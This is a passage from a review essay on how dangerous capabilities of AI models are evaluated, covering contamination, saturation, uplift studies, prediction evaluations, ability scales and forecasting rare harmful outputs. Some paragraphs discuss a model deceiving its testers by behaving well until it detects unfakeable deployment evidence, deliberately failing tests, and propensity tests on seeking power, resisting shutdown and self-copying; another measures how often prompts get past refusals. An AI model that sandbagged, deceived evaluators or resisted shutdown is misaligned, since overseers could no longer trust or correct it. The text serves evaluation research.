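| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors that models make | No count |
| Justify the test's construct validity | 53.4% offered evidence |

Convenience sampling, which means using whatever items are easily available, is the problem most directly relevant to new prompts. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Random sampling would fix this, but only if designers could first define the whole range of tasks, and they can't do that for misuse.

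The counts are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. These include many dangerous-capability evaluations, and they may be better or worse than the tests reviewed. The recommendations come from the reviewers' judgement and established measurement theory, and Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that follow them give results that carry over better.

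### Keeping test data private

Private test items prevent the most direct kind of contamination, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never had. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training, could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for these items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with a private test set, notes that evaluators can sometimes detect contamination later but can't undo it.

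Keeping a test private makes its results harder for others to reproduce and hides its mistakes. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, which outsiders can't do with a private test.

A neutral host can reduce this problem by keeping the data from developers while publishing the rules and results. NIST launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Data providers supply an original dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models in a closed environment and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with results from one model on three tests, none of which is a dangerous-capability evaluation. The tests involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos.

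Keeping test data hidden does not make the results general. NIST warns on its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page that performance on the current tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". It hopes that some generalisation will be possible once the programme has many more datasets.

### Does privacy keep a test useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. They measured saturation by comparing the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

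$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

$S$ approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Suppose the top five models on a 400-item test score between 88 and 90 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items in their error formula to keep huge benchmarks from dominating, so the 400 items count as 20. $S$ is then 0.96, which they class as very high saturation. If all 400 items counted, $S$ would be 0.44, or moderate.

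By Akhtar and colleagues' measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That number depends heavily on the square root in the measure. When they counted every item instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same saturation class.

Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and several stayed unsaturated for years. This suggests expert curation slows saturation, but the evidence is not strong. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. When the researchers analysed all the factors together, age and number of items had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of items is partly built into the measure, since more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower $S$.

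The finding about privacy is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. More importantly, saturation and contamination are different problems. A private test will saturate if several models master its subject, and its high scores will then be accurate. If one model has memorised the answers to a public test and pulled ahead of the rest, the test may look unsaturated even though that model's score is inflated. Akhtar and colleagues show that designers shouldn't rely on secrecy to keep a test difficult, but they did not measure whether secrecy prevents memorised answers from inflating scores.

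A better way to test for contamination is to compare public and private items from the same benchmark. *GIM* (2026), which introduces a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, made this comparison for 47 model configurations. Ability estimates from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public half, so publication had not noticeably inflated scores on that benchmark at that time.

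Even this check can miss inflation from overtraining on a type of task, which *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes from contamination by particular test items. Keeping test items secret can't prevent such overtraining. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained some of its French and English models on public test sets. These models also improved on some benchmarks left out of that training, by up to 17 percentage points on a set of medical questions. They may have learned useful knowledge or just become better at such tests, and a score on more questions of the same type would not show which.

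## Should a test aim to understand the model or to answer a question about one use?

Evaluators design a use-driven evaluation to answer a question about one use, threat or decision, and an understanding-driven evaluation to find out what abilities a model has, so that they can predict its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model that does well on medical tests may have learned medicine or may only have become good at the tests. Someone who needs it to answer exam questions could accept either explanation, but someone predicting how it will handle an unfamiliar case needs to know which is true. The labels describe tendencies, not organised schools, and many evaluations have something of both.

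### Earlier versions of the distinction

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, drew a similar distinction for algorithms that search for solutions to hard puzzles. Researchers usually compared a new algorithm's speed with that of established ones on standard problems, and published the result if the new one was faster. Hooker called this competitive testing. It showed which algorithm was faster but not why, because each one combined many techniques. Hooker compared it to learning structural engineering only by building whole bridges, with no laboratory experiments on materials.

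In what Hooker called scientific testing, researchers change one thing at a time. For example, Hooker and a colleague studied algorithms that take a list of statements such as "x or y" and "not x or y" and decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter makes every statement hold. Many of these algorithms pick a letter, try it as true and then as false, and repeat this on the simpler subproblems that remain. The two researchers wanted to know why some rules for picking the letter work better than others, so they wrote simple programs that differed only in the rule. One theory was that good rules produce subproblems that probably have a solution, but its predictions failed. The results were consistent with a second theory, that good rules simplify the problem as much as possible. The programs were slower than the best available, so they would have lost a competition based on speed.

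Hooker also recommended deliberately atypical test problems, because standard problems differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell what makes one harder than another. Gekker and colleagues gave almost the opposite advice, which was to make hacking tests as realistic as possible.

In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) draw a related distinction between learner-centric evaluations, which assess a learning algorithm, and application-centric ones, which predict what will happen when people use a trained model. They compare the second kind to asking whether a glass is good. A parent wants a glass that won't break for a toddler, but an impressive one when serving wine to a boss. Hutchinson and colleagues cite Hooker but disagree that competitive testing is mere development, because engineering research has its own goals.

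These two distinctions don't match exactly, because Hooker associates ranking with development, while Hutchinson and colleagues consider ranking algorithms a typical goal of learner-centric work, which is closer to science. Neither distinction fits dangerous-capability evaluation perfectly, because evaluators want to know about one trained model, whichever algorithm produced it.

In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 papers into six groups, which they say are not rigid categories. They also recorded whether the researchers wanted to compare systems, understand them or gain assurance about them. Benchmarking, which is mainly for comparison, accounted for 57 per cent of the papers. Dangerous-capability evaluations belong to the "Evals" group, which accounted for 10 per cent. Assurance and understanding are both common motives in that group.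 The sample was chosen partly for its variety, so these percentages are not good estimates for the whole field. The survey gives no reason to think that evaluators of dangerous capabilities have divided into two camps.

### From a decision to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues illustrate the use-driven approach with an official who must decide whether to allow a model's release. The official fears that the model could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

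The official first settles how the results will be used. In the example, experts will interpret them, and the decision covers only the next year and only infrastructure in the official's territory. These limits make the test smaller. If the territory has no nuclear plants, for instance, the evaluators don't need a nuclear scenario.

The next step is the threat model. The official is concerned about insiders, meaning developers who work at the facilities, and wants to cover every type of infrastructure.

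The evaluators then identify the critical capabilities, those that would help such a person most. Gekker and colleagues suggest looking for skills that attackers lack, that are the hardest part of the work, or that would let them attack on a much larger scale. An insider can already program and knows the facility, so help with either adds little. Researching a target from outside matters in many attacks but not in this one. The evaluators decide to test whether the model can help an attacker who controls one computer reach others on the same network.

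Finally, they set a threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. In the example, the model reaches the threshold if its code spreads through the network and causes damage 10 per cent of the time. The evaluators can run the test against the security products that local infrastructure has to use, because code that standard products would stop is unlikely to do harm at a monitored facility. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute is much more damaging after the results are known.

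The 10 per cent figure is only a working assumption, and evaluators would still have to decide whether it refers to attempts or networks. Success on a tenth of attempts against every network could be more dangerous than success against only a tenth of networks, because an insider could keep trying until an attempt worked or the failures raised an alarm.

The threat model should also determine how hard evaluators try to bring out the capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests that a test for unskilled attackers might use only prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while a test for experts could include retraining the model and building a scaffold. Evaluators can also give the model hints about what the attacker already knows. In the official's case, they might describe how the facility is organised, so that the model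 doesn't fail at a step where an insider would need no help. The same paper warns that tests run on a very small budget may underestimate what well-funded attackers could do.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues generally for starting with the threat, because even an impressive skill is dangerous only when it weakens an obstacle on a credible route to harm. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment does little for an amateur who has no centrifuges or fissile material, but it might help a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. The model's score on a test of nuclear physics knowledge would be the same in both cases.

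### The case for measuring uplift

If the danger depends on what a person could already do, evaluators can measure the difference the model makes. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that this uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. They object that adversarial testing usually ends when a model produces harmful content, so it doesn't show whether a person could act on that content or what the same person could have done with a search engine.

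They recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. If average performance in these conditions is $H$, $A$ and $HA$, they define

$$U = \frac{HA}{H} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{HA}{\max(H, A)}$$

where $U$ is the uplift and $S$, the synergy, compares the combination with the better of its two parts. Suppose people with a search engine score 20 out of 100 on a safe proxy task, the model alone scores 50, and people with the model score 40. The uplift is 2, but the synergy is only 0.8, so people would have done better to submit the model's own work. A study without the model-alone condition would have missed this, and would have understated the danger from an attacker who left the whole task to the model.

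When people can't do a task at all without the model, $H$ is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given them a new ability.

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as $U$, people's success rate with the model divided by their success rate without it. They consider this ratio comparable across tasks because it has no units, but it can mislead. If the model raises the success rate from 1 to 5 per cent, $U$ is 5. If it raises the rate from 40 to 80 per cent, $U$ is only 2, although the model has added ten times as many successes. They also suggest planning studies around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a ratio of 5. If more than 20 per cent of people succeed without help, no model could reach that ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to publish the underlying scores, which would let readers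 spot such cases.

Uplift is a good measure for a release decision because it excludes what attackers could do without the model. But a large uplift study can take months, and the developer may have released a newer model by then. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. This would work only if benchmark scores can predict uplift.

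### Isolating an ability in a simple setting

Understanding-driven evaluators often choose tasks that no attacker would care about. As a typical example, Burden and colleagues cite a study in which Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" tend not to learn "B is A", a failure called the "reversal curse". Suppose researchers invent a novelist and a novel, and train a model on the sentence "Marta Voss is the author of *The Tin Orchard*". The model may name the novel when asked what Voss wrote, but fail to name Voss when asked who wrote the novel. Because both are invented, the reversed sentence can't have appeared elsewhere in the model's training data.

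An evaluator who knows about the reversal curse has a reason to ask about a fact in both directions before concluding that a model doesn't know it. But the experiment doesn't indicate how dangerous any model is.

A more ambitious approach is to measure the ability itself. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) recommends identifying the measurable features that make each task harder, called its demands, and modelling how these and the system's ability together determine success. Researchers have used this method to test object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. A test might vary how long the object stays hidden and the number of hiding places. Adding harder items would lower the share of correct answers but should not change the estimate of ability. Burden considers this independence from the mix of items a main advantage of the method.

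That advantage depends on identifying the right demands. If models fail for a reason the evaluators left out, such as a cluttered picture, the estimate will change with the amount of clutter in the test. Burden also says that there are few specific tests with high validity and predictive power. Burden and colleagues add that such tests require detailed mathematical modelling, and that theories of human psychology may not suit AI systems.

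Use-driven evaluators need theory too. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating any score as evidence of a capability presupposes a theory of what that capability is. In their experiments, reported performance could depend strongly on the assumptions used to analyse it. An official who treats a 10 per cent success rate as a measure of a model's danger relies on such assumptions, even if no one has written them down.

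Knowing why a model succeeds can reveal where it will fail. Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Model Science*, describe models that seemed excellent at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. But many were recognising features of particular hospitals, such as medical devices visible in the images. These models might have passed a use-driven test confined to those hospitals, but the result would have been a poor guide to their performance elsewhere.

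Biecek and colleagues also argue that findings about how models work last longer than benchmarks. Their example is induction heads, small mechanisms that help a model continue a repeated pattern, which researchers discovered in GPT-2. They write that this finding is still relevant to GPT-4, while the benchmarks that GPT-2 saturated in 2019 are not. But one favourable example doesn't show that most such findings last.

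### Do evaluators need to look inside the model?

A more demanding proposal is to evaluate the model's behaviour and also require the developer to show that it understands what kind of model its training produced, and why. The evidence could come from studying the model's internal workings, and the standard would become stricter as models became more capable.

The main reason for the proposal is that a model might deliberately deceive its testers. It could behave well until it saw evidence its testers could not fake, such as the prime factors of certain very large numbers, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Such a model would pass every behavioural test, however realistic.

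This argument is much stronger for alignment, or how a model tends to behave, than for capabilities. To find out whether a model can do something, evaluators can train it on the task. How much the result proves then depends on the training:

| What evaluators do before the test | What they must assume about the model |
|---|---|
| No training on the task | It isn't choosing to fail |
| Reward it for succeeding | It doesn't avoid ever trying the successful approach, which would leave nothing to reward |
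| Train it on correct answers to similar items | It can't manipulate the effect of training on itself |

The last assumption is the safest, because a model would need detailed knowledge of its own training to break it. Behavioural tests may therefore be enough to measure capabilities until models far exceed human ability. This was a judgement made in 2023, not an experimental result, and models have advanced a great deal since. It also depends on having correct answers to train on. Nobody can supply these for attacks that no human expert could carry out, so evaluators would have to reward success instead.

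None of this helps with alignment, because training a model to behave well on a test changes the tendency the test was supposed to measure, so evaluators would still not know how the model behaved by default. The proposal therefore relies on understanding the model to assess alignment and keeps behavioural tests for capabilities.

Nobody knows how to prove that a developer understands a model. One method checks whether a proposed explanation accounts for a behaviour, but the useless explanation that every part of the model matters would pass. Developers could instead be asked to predict the model's behaviour, but they could do this without understanding it, by training a similar model and seeing what it does. Biecek and colleagues, who favour studying models' internal workings, report that different methods of identifying what a model relies on often contradict each other. Checking which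 method is right would require already knowing what the model relies on.

Biecek and colleagues also consider the objection that enough empirical testing might make such understanding unnecessary. They reply that testers can cover only the situations they anticipate, and can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is well-intentioned or has learned to recognise tests. This reply is weaker for capabilities, because evaluators can train the model on the task. Their own account of medicine also gives the objection some support, since doctors used aspirin for more than seven decades before anyone discovered how it works.

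### What each kind of test gives up

The official's test shows how narrow a use-driven result can be, since it covers one kind of attacker for one year. The evaluators deliberately left out the ability to research a target from a distance, which will matter if the official later becomes concerned about outsiders. If facilities install new security products, a success rate measured against the old ones will be out of date. Saturation can also make the test obsolete, so Gekker and colleagues recommend estimating a suite's shelf life in advance. Even while it is current, the test provides no information about biological weapons.

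Narrow results are also hard to combine. Jin and colleagues note that existing dangerous-capability measurements are often specific to one company or one capability, or cannot be put together into a single profile. Yet many proposals for regulating AI assume that comparable measurements exist.

A test that aims to understand the model can be relevant to more threats, but someone must still work out what its result implies about a particular harm. Suppose a simple test shows that a model can reliably carry out plans of 200 dependent steps. This is relevant to hacking, laboratory work and AI research. It doesn't show that the model could damage a water plant, because the attack might depend on a skill that the test left out, or on access that the attacker doesn't have. To reach a conclusion about the plant, the official would need the same threat model as before.

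In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan gives arguments for both approaches when discussing which tests to use for predicting results in advance. One hypothesis is that tests should target specific uses, such as cyberattacks, because knowing how results generalise in one use may not help with another. On the other hand, simpler environments may give clearer insights, though these "may not be immediately relevant to any deployment setting". Chan doesn't choose between them. The first hypothesis seriously challenges testing that aims to understand the model, because a result from a simple setting loses most of its advantage if generalisation has to be studied afresh for every use. Whether it has to be is an empirical question.

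The aims also conflict in the details of test design. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross et al., 2025) lists four purposes an evaluation may have: guiding development, which favours speed and detailed diagnosis; choosing between models, which favours standard conditions; deployment, which favours caution; and research, which favours a sound theoretical basis. One evaluation can serve several purposes, but according to the paper their priorities often conflict. In the official's case, a cautious evaluator would give the model good tools, hints and several attempts all at once, because missing a dangerous capability is the worst error. A researcher would add these one at a time to learn which of them matters, so the same run can't serve both aims.

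### Can one suite serve both aims?

A suite can include both kinds of run, even though a single run can't serve both aims equally well. Gekker and colleagues usually recommend tests of different scopes, from a single sub-skill to a complete operation. For the official's decision, a few full attacks on a simulated facility could show whether the model reaches the threshold. Shorter tests could vary one feature at a time, such as the size of the network or the amount of information the model must track.

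The shorter tests would help most if the model failed the full simulation, because they could help show why. If it lost track of information, a new version with a better memory might succeed, and the official should expect the result to go out of date soon. A better memory might make no difference if the model failed because the security products caught it every time. Irregular's separate scores already provide some of this diagnosis for GPT-6 Astra, which was much weaker at evasion than at attacking networks.

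The main drawback is the number of tasks required. Hooker recommends creating a set of problems for every combination of the features being studied. Three features with three levels each make 27 combinations, so ten tasks per combination would make 270. That is practical for short automated tests but not for long agent tasks. Even a complete set of short tests couldn't replace the full simulation, because a model that can perform every step separately may still fail to combine them.

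Uplift studies can also serve both aims. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to develop causal theories of why people do better with a model. The model might supply information they lack, speed up work they could do anyway, or suggest approaches they wouldn't have considered. If a study finds that a model mostly saves time, its uplift should shrink when participants have several weeks instead of one afternoon, and researchers could test this prediction. Researchers who knew only that the uplift ratio was 2 would have no reason to expect the change.

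Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk, evaluating their models and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. The evaluations should also include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", according to a passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Open-ended testing is less systematic than Hooker's experiments, but it can reveal a capability that nobody included in a scenario.

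If a suite mixes full simulations with deliberately artificial exercises, a single average over both would not answer the official's question and would hide whatever the exercises had revealed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that reports state which decisions the results inform, which outcomes would trigger which actions, and what readers should not use the results for. Evaluators could give this information separately for each part of a mixed suite.

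According to Burden and colleagues, developers of leading models commonly combine benchmarks with safety evaluations, but other combinations of methods are relatively uncommon. Limited budgets may be one reason. An evaluator who can afford only one kind of test should probably choose a use-driven one when a decision about a known threat is due soon, because a general finding would not prove the link to harm. Simple, controlled tests are better value when the evaluator must advise on many threats or a series of new models, since a separate use-driven suite for each would cost far more.

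## Can evaluators predict results on tests they have not run?

An evaluator who understands why a model passed some tests and failed others should be able to predict how it will do on new ones. Evaluators can therefore check generalisation directly by writing down a forecast, running the new test and comparing the two. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an influential account of construct validity that also depends on prediction, in which a measure of an ability is valid if it correlates with measures of other abilities as a theory predicts.

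### Prediction evaluations

Chan proposes formalising this check as a "prediction evaluation". In the main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a high-risk model.

1. The developer submits the model and the results of its own tests, the initial evaluations.
2. The regulator prepares a separate set of test evaluations. These may use more varied inputs, give the model different tools or set different tasks.
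3. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer's staff, in a monitored setting where they can't run them on the model.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more thorough testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the predictions improve.

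Chan puts chance at about 50 per cent for yes-or-no predictions, but that is right only if the model passes about half of the new tests. If it fails 90 tests out of 100, a developer who always predicts failure will be right 90 times without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a standard that avoids this problem, which is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

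A regulator may want to penalise underestimates of a dangerous capability more heavily than overestimates, but that would give developers a reason to guess high every time. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan offers this as a proposal, not a tested method, and isn't sure it is worth the trouble. A developer who doubts that its results generalise could simply run more tests. If the model seems safe on those as well, the developer may be justified in trusting it, even if some results were surprising. This is a strong objection, because grading the predictions requires running the new tests anyway. Predictions mainly add evidence about tasks that nobody can safely run. A developer with a good record of predictions is more credible about those tasks, provided they resemble the ones used for grading.

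Chan also worries that everyone may predict test results so badly that comparing developers would be pointless. Several studies have measured how well people and programs make such predictions, mostly on general benchmarks.

### Predicting from a description alone

The hardest version of the problem is to predict a score from only a description of the test. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each with a description that left out the test's name and any results, and asked other language models to predict the scores. On papers from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points out of 100, compared with 23.0 points for guessing the overall average every time.

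Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning did worse. They made 20 predictions each and were wrong by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. This supports Chan's second doubt, though the sample is small. GPT-5 was better at ranking than at predicting exact scores. Given two parts of the same benchmark, it could usually predict on which one the model being evaluated would score lower.

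GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 15.8 points on 63 results from safety benchmarks, a broader category than dangerous-capability evaluations. Its error on other results was similar. But neither GPT-5 nor the students had the same model's results on other tests, which Chan would give a developer.

### Predicting from other scores

Results on other tests help a great deal in predicting a model's score on a test that has not been run. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found only 23 per cent of the possible scores and wanted to predict the rest.

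Their method gives each model two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and each benchmark two weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$. If $s$ is the model's score as a proportion, then roughly

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} \approx u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$$

A program finds the values that best fit the known scores and uses them to fill in the missing ones. Two values per model explained over 90 per cent of the variation between models on the benchmarks they had in common, and adding a third made predictions worse.

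When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. It was 4.83 points when they imitated a real release by predicting the scores of 27 models, using only data from before each model came out and five of its own scores. Half of the errors were larger, and even a typical one could matter near a threshold. An official who considers a 10 per cent success rate dangerous could not rely on a prediction of 7 per cent to show that a model is below that level.

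The method can predict a new model's score on an existing benchmark, but it can't predict results on a completely new one, because it needs other models' scores to estimate the benchmark's weights. The researchers excluded benchmarks with fewer than eight scores. The benchmarks mainly test mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge, so the typical error may differ for dangerous capabilities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn against dropping a benchmark just because its scores are predictable, since running it can still show where a model fails or whether it was trained on the test.

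### Separating ability from size

Two numbers that predict scores well aren't necessarily abilities. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a statistical analysis may find one "general ability" that mostly reflects size. Single benchmarks also have quirks, such as an awkward answer format, that can distort an estimate of ability. In a thesis posted in February 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tries to separate all three. In simplified form, with one ability, the model is

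$$\text{ability} = w\,\ln(\text{size}) + \text{remainder} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \text{loading} \times \text{ability} + \text{quirk}$$

Kearns first transforms the scores to allow for guessing and the 100 per cent ceiling. The loading is how strongly a test depends on the ability. A model's size affects its score only through that ability, and the quirk term covers anything peculiar to one test.

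Kearns applied this model, with five abilities, to 4,395 openly available language models and 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. A standard analysis had produced one dominant factor, accounting for 72 per cent of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns's model replaced it with three substantial abilities, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. The first matters most for simple counting and parsing, while the third appears mainly in the largest models and helps with tracking several steps. A version with transformed scores but no size term produced almost the same three abilities, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the transformation seems to have done more than the size term to break up the dominant factor.

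Kearns tested prediction by leaving out each set of puzzles in turn and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the missing set to estimate how scores on that set related to those abilities, and predicted the highest 20 per cent from that relationship. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method without a quirk term and 3.561 for predictions from size alone.

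The improvement over the earlier method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, and a fair coin tossed 19 times would land heads at least that often about 18 per cent of the time. One set, "Temporal sequences", accounts for about 70 per cent of the average improvement. The study shows how one might separate ability from size and quirks, but it doesn't establish that doing so improves predictions. It included no dangerous-capability evaluations. It also included no models from 2026, because the leaderboard that supplied the data closed in March 2025.

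The ADeLe Team, who favour a different approach, point out that when researchers find abilities by comparing models, the results depend on which models are in the sample. If every model lacks an ability, that ability causes no differences in their scores, so the analysis can't find it. This is particularly serious for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators most need warning of an ability that no earlier model had.

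### Ability scales

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the abilities in advance. It uses 18 scales, most of them for general abilities such as logical reasoning or for areas of knowledge such as natural science. Two others record how unusual a test item is and how much work it involves. Each scale has written criteria for grading an item from 0, meaning it doesn't require the ability at all, to 5 or above. For example, a question about where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

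GPT-4o applied the criteria to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its grades agreed well with those of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The grades also revealed problems with construct validity. MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation, but its items mainly test whether a model can attend to all the information it receives.

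Each tested model receives a profile on the same scales. Its level for an ability is the difficulty at which it gets about half the items right. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 has a level of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. It scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose typical items require only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It scored 13.3 per cent on the hard part of OlymMATH, where many items require level 4 or 5.

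Comparing the profile with an item's grades gives a rough prediction. To make more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models. Each program estimated the model's chance of success from an item's grades and from how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this method with two programs that worked from the question's text. One was a language model with extra training, and the other used only an average of numerical codes for the words.

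Their measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that a program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gives the full comparison. The figures are averages weighted towards the models with higher scores.

| Basis of the prediction | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
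|---|---|---|---|
| Ability grades | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar tasks, the ability grades predicted results no better than a language model reading the question, but they did better on unfamiliar tasks, which matter most for generalisation. The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

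Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This may be a misreading of the AUROC of 0.88 for predictions about GPT-4o, which was measured on familiar tasks and isn't a percentage of correct predictions. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85.

Predictions were worse on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the largest drop for any of the 15 models, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the benchmarks contain too few items hard enough for the strongest models to fail. The problem is probably worse for the models of late 2026, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have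 appeared since they developed the scales.

Grading an item requires only its text, so the method can predict results for a task that no model has attempted. However, Zhou and colleagues tested it only on general benchmarks, which include few tasks that require a model to act over many steps. They invite others to add scales for safety. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's secondary authors, describes scales for propensities as a future extension.

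### Forecasting rare outputs

A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still comply occasionally after release, when it receives millions of prompts. The upper bound for a test with no successes ignores how close each prompt came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by measuring this. They call a prompt's chance of producing the harmful output its elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most prompts but varies widely, and the highest value among the prompts tried is likely to rise as people try more of them.

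Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests how fast the highest probability should rise. If one prompt in $n$ has an elicitation probability of at least $p_n$, then for large $n$

$$-\ln p_n \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten most successful prompts in a test and then extend the curve to larger numbers.

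In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01 per cent chance of success and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1 per cent chance. The left side of the formula therefore falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces it by another quarter, the best of 10,000 prompts should succeed about 0.6 per cent of the time and the best of 100,000 about 2 per cent.

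Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models and the versions of those models that had received only general training. Another language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time overall, and 86 per cent of the time when the researchers predicted from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error across all the settings was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

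Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. They tested predictions over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They expect the method to work at the scale of real use, with millions or billions of prompts, but checking that would have cost too much.

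This is the only one of these methods designed for harmful outputs, but it does not test a dangerous capability in the usual sense. The models had learned to refuse such requests, so the experiment mostly measured how often a prompt got past the refusal. To save time, the researchers usually calculated the probability of one sentence or keyword, which doesn't show whether a full answer would help anyone. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt and counted those that contained the keyword. The method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts 75 per cent of the time.

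They also tested propensities, using multiple-choice questions about whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, from run to run. Forecasts of the highest probability that any system prompt would give the harmful answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no system prompt in the initial test had made the harmful answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

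The experiments used only Claude 3 and 3.5 models, so the results don't show how well the method works on models from 2026. The method also assumes that prompts after release will come from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling from records of past use or a small trial release, but they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and users may find new uses for it.

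## Do high scores on biology tests carry over to the laboratory?

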